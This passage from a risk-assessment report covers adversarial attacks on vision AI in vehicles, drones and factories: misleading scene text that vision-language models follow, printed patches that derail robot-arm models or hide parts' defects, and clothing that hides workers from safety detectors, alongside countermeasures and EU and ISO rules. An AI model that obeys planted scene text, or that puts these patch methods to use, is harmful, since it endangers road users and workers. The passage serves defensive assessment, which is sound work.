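GPT-4o is an old model by December 2026, but newer models have the same problem. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models, including Gemini 3 Flash, on tasks for wearable cameras and found that they still struggled to distinguish text in the scene from what the user wanted, especially when the text suited the scene. Driving models that write out their reasoning are also vulnerable. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports that attacks on the planned path succeeded in 72% of closed-loop tests against one such model, Alpamayo1, and in 48% against its successor.

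Ignoring all text would stop these attacks but would also make a car ignore a "road closed" sign. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on both misleading and helpful messages, mainly in image-editing and household tasks. A system built on GPT-5 followed none of the misleading messages but only 3.7% of the helpful ones. When one model listed the messages in the picture and another decided which to trust, the system followed 97% of the helpful messages and still none of the misleading ones. An assessor should ask vendors for both figures, because a system that ignores all text could also get a perfect score on attacks.

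### What happens when the software is wrong

The same perception error can have different consequences in a car with a driver, a driverless taxi and a drone. The table describes typical designs, and individual products vary.

| | Driver assistance | Driverless taxi | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, often with radar | Usually cameras, radar and lidar | Cameras and satellite positioning, sometimes with obstacle sensors |
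| Operating area | Most roads the driver chooses | Mapped streets the company chooses | Open air, often over unfamiliar ground |
| Fallback | The driver takes over | The car stops or pulls over, and remote staff may advise it | It hovers, lands or returns, or a pilot takes over |
| Error the fallback handles badly | A sudden one at high speed | A false reason to stop in traffic | One that leaves the tracker confident |

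A driver-assistance system has the least predictable surroundings, and its fallback, the driver, takes at least a second to react. The carmaker should therefore test the system at its highest operating speed and include the driver's reaction time.

A driverless taxi company can lower its cars' speed limit on a street or stop serving it, and can compare a detected sign with its map. The map isn't enough on its own, because the car also has to obey temporary roadwork signs that may not be on it. Stopping is a sensible response to most failures, but it helps an attacker who wants to block a junction. The company should therefore test how long a car stays stopped after a false object has gone.

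Hovering is usually safer for a drone than stopping in traffic is for a car, but a drone hovers only if it detects a problem. Xie and colleagues designed their patterns to keep the tracker's confidence high so that the drone would keep following its target.

### Whether an attack has caused a road crash

Whether a deliberate adversarial attack has ever caused a crash on a public road remains an open question. The vehicle experiments described here include no report of one, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, because the experiments did not include a search of accident investigations, insurance claims or court records. The conference keynote that described confirmed vehicle security incidents as largely limited to theft and engine-chip tuning is also weak evidence, because it was not a survey of crashes.

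An investigator might fail to recognise an adversarial attack after a crash. A projected pattern leaves nothing behind, and someone can peel a sticker off a sign before the police arrive. Without the original video, the crash would look like an ordinary detection failure.

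## Applying the assessment to factories and industrial robots

A factory controls almost everything its cameras see, whereas a car's camera has to handle whatever is on the road. The factory also controls who comes near the cameras, so the likely attacker is someone it has let in, a supplier, or an intruder on its network. Inspecting parts, guiding robots and detecting people near machines need separate assessments, because the same kind of error can spoil a product in one and injure a worker in another.

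| | Inspecting parts | Guiding a robot | Detecting people near machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A defective part reaches a customer | The robot drops or misplaces something, or stops | The robot hits or traps a worker |
| Plausible attackers | A supplier who wants bad parts accepted, an insider, a network intruder | A saboteur on the staff, a supplier whose trays or packaging the camera sees, a network intruder | An insider who wants fewer stops, a network intruder; also a visitor whose clothing fools the detector by accident |
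| What the factory fixes | Lighting, camera position, part orientation, background | Camera position, work surface, usually lighting | Fences, entrances, workwear, camera position |
| Example of a failure | A casting with a crack longer than 2 mm leaves the factory | The arm releases a part outside its tray, or stands still for over 30 seconds | The arm is still moving when a person comes within its reach |

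### A scene that hardly changes

On an inspection line, every part arrives in the same position under the same lamps, and good castings look much alike. Software can therefore find a stray sticker by comparing each picture with a stored one. On a street, passing shadows would cause false alarms all day if software used the same method.

The regularity also helps an insider, because a mark on a casting has to work from only one position. Even a patch designed for a single view, like the *AdvScene* patches that have almost no range, may work under a fixed camera.

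Loss of image detail gives little protection against an attack, because the camera can capture even small marks. If an image 2,000 pixels wide covers 100 millimetres, a mark 1 millimetre wide spans 20 pixels. An insider can also test the attack on the production line itself.

The factory can make its lighting less predictable by choosing at random which of two lamps, on opposite sides, lights each part. The shadow in a crack changes when the light comes from the other side, while a flat printed mark looks much the same. The attacker then needs a mark that hides the crack under both lamps. The factory also has to check that normal inspection works under both.

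### What researchers have attacked in inspection

Many inspection systems use anomaly detection, in which the software learns what normal parts look like and flags anything different. According to *Component-aware anomaly detection framework for adjustable and logical industrial visual inspection* (2023), this has become popular because the factory doesn't need to collect many defective samples and the software can catch new kinds of defect. A supplier's mark is unusual, so an anomaly detector may well reject the part because of it. A classifier that has learned only a list of known defects is less likely to do so. Neither outcome is certain, and a mark that resembles ordinary machining could get past both systems.

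The published attacks are mostly digital. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) used MVTec AD, a public collection of industrial images in 15 categories, and changed each pixel by at most 2 parts in 255. The score is the chance that the detector rates a random defective item as more abnormal than a random good one, so guessing would score 50%. On leather, an earlier detector with a built-in defence, called RAE, fell from 61.0% to 6.1%, while the paper's own design, AdvRAD, fell only from 100% to 97.8%. On carpet, RAE fell from 36.1% to zero, but its score was already below 50% without an attack.

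An attacker has to make changes that small to the image after the camera has taken it, so the threat comes from a network intruder rather than a supplier marking parts with a paint pen. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (2023) describes such an intruder, who exploits a weakness in the inspection camera and tampers with its data. The researchers worked on inspection tasks from two manufacturers, Philips Consumer Lifestyle in the Netherlands and Iber-Oleff in Portugal, and used four standard methods to attack a classifier in a testbed. At least one of the defences they tried, TotalVarMin, failed to protect the classifier.

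None of these studies reports a physical attack on a running production line. To test whether a supplier's mark could get defective parts past inspection, the factory therefore has to make its own adversarial mark, put it on real defective parts and run them past the camera. It also has to run defective parts that carry an ordinary mark of the same size for comparison.

To help detect a network intruder, staff can send a part with a known defect down the line at an unannounced time each shift. If the station passes it, something is wrong with the camera, the software or the data between them. The test part should look like an ordinary defective part, or the intruder can let the system reject it while hiding the real defects.

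### Fifty marked parts

Suppose a supplier puts a mark on 50 defective parts in a delivery, and the mark hides the defect from the inspection camera in 60% of them. The camera rejects 20 and passes 30. The factory then gives a random share of all passed parts a second check that reliably finds the defect. If that share is s, and n defective parts have passed the camera:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

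| Share of passed parts checked | Chance of finding at least one of the 30 | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 0.6 |
| 5% | 79% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 96% | 3 |

Even the 10% check misses 27 defective parts on average. It is useful as a warning, so finding one defective part has to put the whole delivery on hold, and parts shouldn't leave the building before the check is finished.

If the factory makes 5,000 parts a day and a check takes 30 seconds, checking 2% takes 50 minutes and checking 10% takes a little over four hours. If the supplier keeps cheating, the 2% check's chance of finding at least one defective part rises to 91% over four deliveries like this one. A mark that hides more defects also makes the second check more likely to catch the supplier. If the mark hides 90% of the defects, 45 defective parts pass, and the 2% check finds at least one of them 60% of the time.

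These figures hold only if the checker picks parts individually and at random. If the checker takes every fiftieth part, an insider can place the marked parts in between. If all 30 marked parts are on one of 50 pallets and the checker opens one pallet at random, the chance of finding them is 2%, although the share of parts checked is the same. The second check must also be independent of the camera, as a pressure test for cracked castings would be.

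*AnomalousPatchCore* (2024) argues that anomaly detection in industry is a screening step, with people stepping in afterwards. People who inspect only the flagged parts won't see the 30 marked parts that passed, but they will see the 20 that failed. If the reject bin holds 100 parts that day, an inspector who examines ten at random has about a 90% chance of picking at least one with the supplier's mark. To notice it, the inspector has to look for odd marks as well as cracks. This check takes a few minutes and is probably the best use of that time against this particular attack.

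A factory could also try using the marked parts it has caught to improve detection. *AnomalousPatchCore* improved the detection of defective items by adding ten real abnormal samples per category.

### Robot arms that follow instructions

Many factory robots repeat a programmed movement and use a camera only to locate the next part. If an attack shifts the reported position by a centimetre, the gripper closes on air or on the wrong edge, and a sensor in the gripper can detect that before the arm moves on. (Striped trays can also upset a stereo camera's distance readings, as they can on a vehicle.)

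A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bottle into the pot", and directly outputs a robot arm's movements. Since no separate program sets the path, a misread image can affect the whole movement.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) report the clearest measurements on a real robot arm in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They gave the attacker only the beginning of a task, by default the first 40 frames. Their software places the patch where the model's attention is strongest, then designs the pattern to draw that attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the arm's path. For the physical test, they printed an 18-centimetre patch and stood it in the workspace, facing an overhead camera. They ran each task 50 times with the patch and 50 times without.

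Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, used an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures. When they placed a printed patch in view of the single fixed camera of a real robot arm, the arm stopped. It resumed when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. They also report a patch that made the arm move forward when it should not have.

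In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether one patch could work on models it wasn't designed for. They designed a 25-centimetre patch using a model called FastWAM, laid it under the object the robot had to handle, and tried it on four other models in simulation.

| Task | Real robot? | Camera view | Success, no patch | Success, ordinary patch | Success, adversarial patch |
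|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle into a pot | Yes | Overhead | 72% | Not tested | 12% |
| Tiger from one bowl to another | Yes | Overhead | 58% | Not tested | 8% |
| Bread slice into a basket | Yes | One fixed camera | Completed | Not tested | Arm stopped; no rate given |
| Four groups of handling tasks, OpenVLA model | No | Simulated | 76.5% | 60.5% | 14.0% |
| The same four groups, FastWAM | No | Scene and wrist | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
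| The same four groups, average of the four other models | No | Scene and wrist | 96.7% | 85.5% | 37.9% |

The attack gain in the first two rows is 60 and 50 percentage points, far more than chance could produce in 50 runs. But without an ordinary patch for comparison, we can't tell how much of the drop came from the adversarial design. In the simulations, a random pattern under the object accounted for 33 of the 63 points lost with FastWAM and 7 of the 62 lost with LaWAM, one of the four other models. A factory that uses a model like FastWAM therefore has a problem with any busy surface, even without an attacker.

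The undisturbed arm in the first test also failed in 28% of runs on one task and 42% on the other. No manufacturer would accept those failure rates in production, so the results from this laboratory system may not apply to a product that a factory would buy.

The patch's effect depends heavily on where it lies. On LaWAM, the version listed in the table cut success to 36.75% when placed under the object, but only to between 81% and 91% at three fixed spots elsewhere on the tabletop. Another model, π0, was more easily disturbed, with about 50% success when the patch lay in the middle. Using the factory's own plain trays and mats would therefore remove the most effective position for the patch, though not every position.

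Moving the patch also lets the attacker choose which step fails. Liu and colleagues took six tasks with two objects each and put the patch under the second object. With two versions of the patch, the robot succeeded in 10 and 7 of 300 runs. In 87% and 90% of the failures, it had handled the first object correctly. A maintenance team could mistake this for a fault in one gripper position or one batch of parts. If a robot keeps failing at the same step, staff should check what is under the part before they recalibrate the arm.

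The studies differ in what the attacker needs. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the model and read some of its internal signals. Having to work from the start of a task is less of an obstacle in a factory, because the robot repeats the same task every minute. Designing the patch took about 50 seconds on one high-end graphics processor. In simulation, blurring or compressing the images only reduced the share of runs that failed under attack from 81% to between 79% and 80%.

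Han and colleagues also attacked without internal access to the model, using only the movements it returned. One patch took up to 204,800 queries (100 rounds of 2,048), or nearly six hours of continuous querying at ten per second. A factory that logs requests to the robot's controller should notice this, but it won't if the attacker queries a downloaded copy of the same model instead.

### People near machines

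A pattern that hides a person from a robot endangers whoever wears it, so an attacker has little reason to wear it. To hurt somebody else, the attacker would have to get the pattern onto that person's clothing or tamper with the camera's data. An insider who is tired of the machine stopping would more likely tape over a sensor or jam a gate switch. Accidents, in which ordinary clothing happens to hide someone from the detector, deserve at least as much attention. A factory can issue plain workwear and test its detector on it, but visitors on a tour wear their own clothes, which the factory can't test in advance.

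The pedestrian patches that hid volunteers at 0.5 to 1.5 metres are more relevant in a factory than on a street, because a camera on a machine may view people from that distance. A camera above the cell mostly sees heads and shoulders, so it may not see a pattern on the chest. The factory should test with people crouching, carrying boxes and standing behind the arm.

A robot arm and a person can get much closer during a short gap in detection. Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second towards a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The controls take 0.2 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to stop. In that half-second the person covers 0.8 metres and the arm about 0.35, so the stop has to begin while they are at least 1.15 metres apart. If a pattern hides the person for one second longer, the gap shrinks by another 2.6 metres, and the camera would have to start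 looking for the person when the two are 3.75 metres apart.

Other safety equipment can contain the error, provided that it can stop the robot without going through the vision software.

| Equipment | What it does when the camera misses a person | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Gate with a safety switch | Stops the arm when the gate opens | Staff can jam the switch |
| Laser scanner or light curtain | Stops the arm when a body enters the zone, whatever pattern it wears | Needs a clear view, and the zone must allow for stopping distance |
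| Speed limit | Leaves more time and softens the blow | A slow arm can still trap someone |
| Force limit | Stops or yields on contact | Contact has already happened, and the tool may be sharp |
| Restart lock | Keeps the arm still until someone presses reset | That person must be able to see the whole cell |
| Emergency stop | Stops the arm when someone presses the button | Someone has to notice first |

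Slowing the arm from 1 metre per second to 0.25 cuts its kinetic energy to a sixteenth. An emergency stop protects workers much less against a first blow, because if a worker takes one second to see the danger and press the button, the faster arm travels a metre before it starts to brake.

The restart lock is easy to overlook. If a person in the cell turns so that a pattern faces the camera, the detector may report that the cell is empty. Without the lock, the arm then starts moving with the person next to it. The tester should therefore include runs in which the system first detects the person and then loses them.

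False detections reduce production. If a poster makes the system detect a person 20 times a day and each stop lasts two minutes, the line loses 40 minutes of production a day.

### What the robot standard requires

ISO 10218 is a voluntary international standard in two parts. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the installation around it. Part 1 has sections on emergency stops, protective stops, speed limits, restart locks and keeping a safe distance from people. It has no separate section on cameras or machine learning, so a camera that stops the robot presumably has to meet the general requirements for safety functions. The standard applies to workplaces that exclude the public, so a factory that runs tours needs a separate assessment for its visitors.

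The 2025 edition adds cybersecurity where it affects robot safety. According to ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an account by a committee member, the standard now requires a cybersecurity risk assessment. An assessor can include adversarial patterns in that assessment, though nothing in the account suggests that the standard requires testing against them.

In the same account, the committee member welcomes the end of a rule that required duplicated safety circuits by default. The new edition instead sets a limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, or about one in 258 years of continuous running. The committee member expects this change to make new sensors easier to adopt. But such a limit covers parts that break at random. A pattern that fools a camera may do so every time someone holds it up, so a camera could meet the limit and still have no resistance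 to attack.

### What EU law requires, and when

The EU's Machinery Regulation is binding, but as of December 2026 it doesn't apply yet. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives the start date as 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The old Machinery Directive |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including a section headed "Protection against corruption", which concerns tampering |
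| By 2 August 2028 | Additional requirements for high-risk AI in machinery |

Manufacturers have tried to postpone the tampering rules. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission to delay them to December 2027, to match the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, arguing that complying twice would be unmanageable. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* sets out the machinery article of the law that amended the regulation in July, and the article contains no such delay. Unless a separate act has postponed them, the tampering rules start in January 2027 with the rest. As with the UN's vehicle rules, it is debatable whether they cover a printed pattern.

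The July law also moved AI in machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these should include the AI Act's duty to deal with adversarial examples where appropriate. EUROGIP cites a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety. A camera used only to detect cracked castings would normally fall outside these rules, because it doesn't protect anyone near the machine.

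A factory that installs a person-detecting camera in 2027 may therefore get one that meets the general safety rules before the AI requirements exist. Following ISO 10218 may not make up for the missing requirements, because the committee member didn't know whether the standard already needs updating for the regulation. The factory can write the missing test into the purchase contract. The test would use the factory's own workwear, and the contract would state the number of runs and how many the system may fail.
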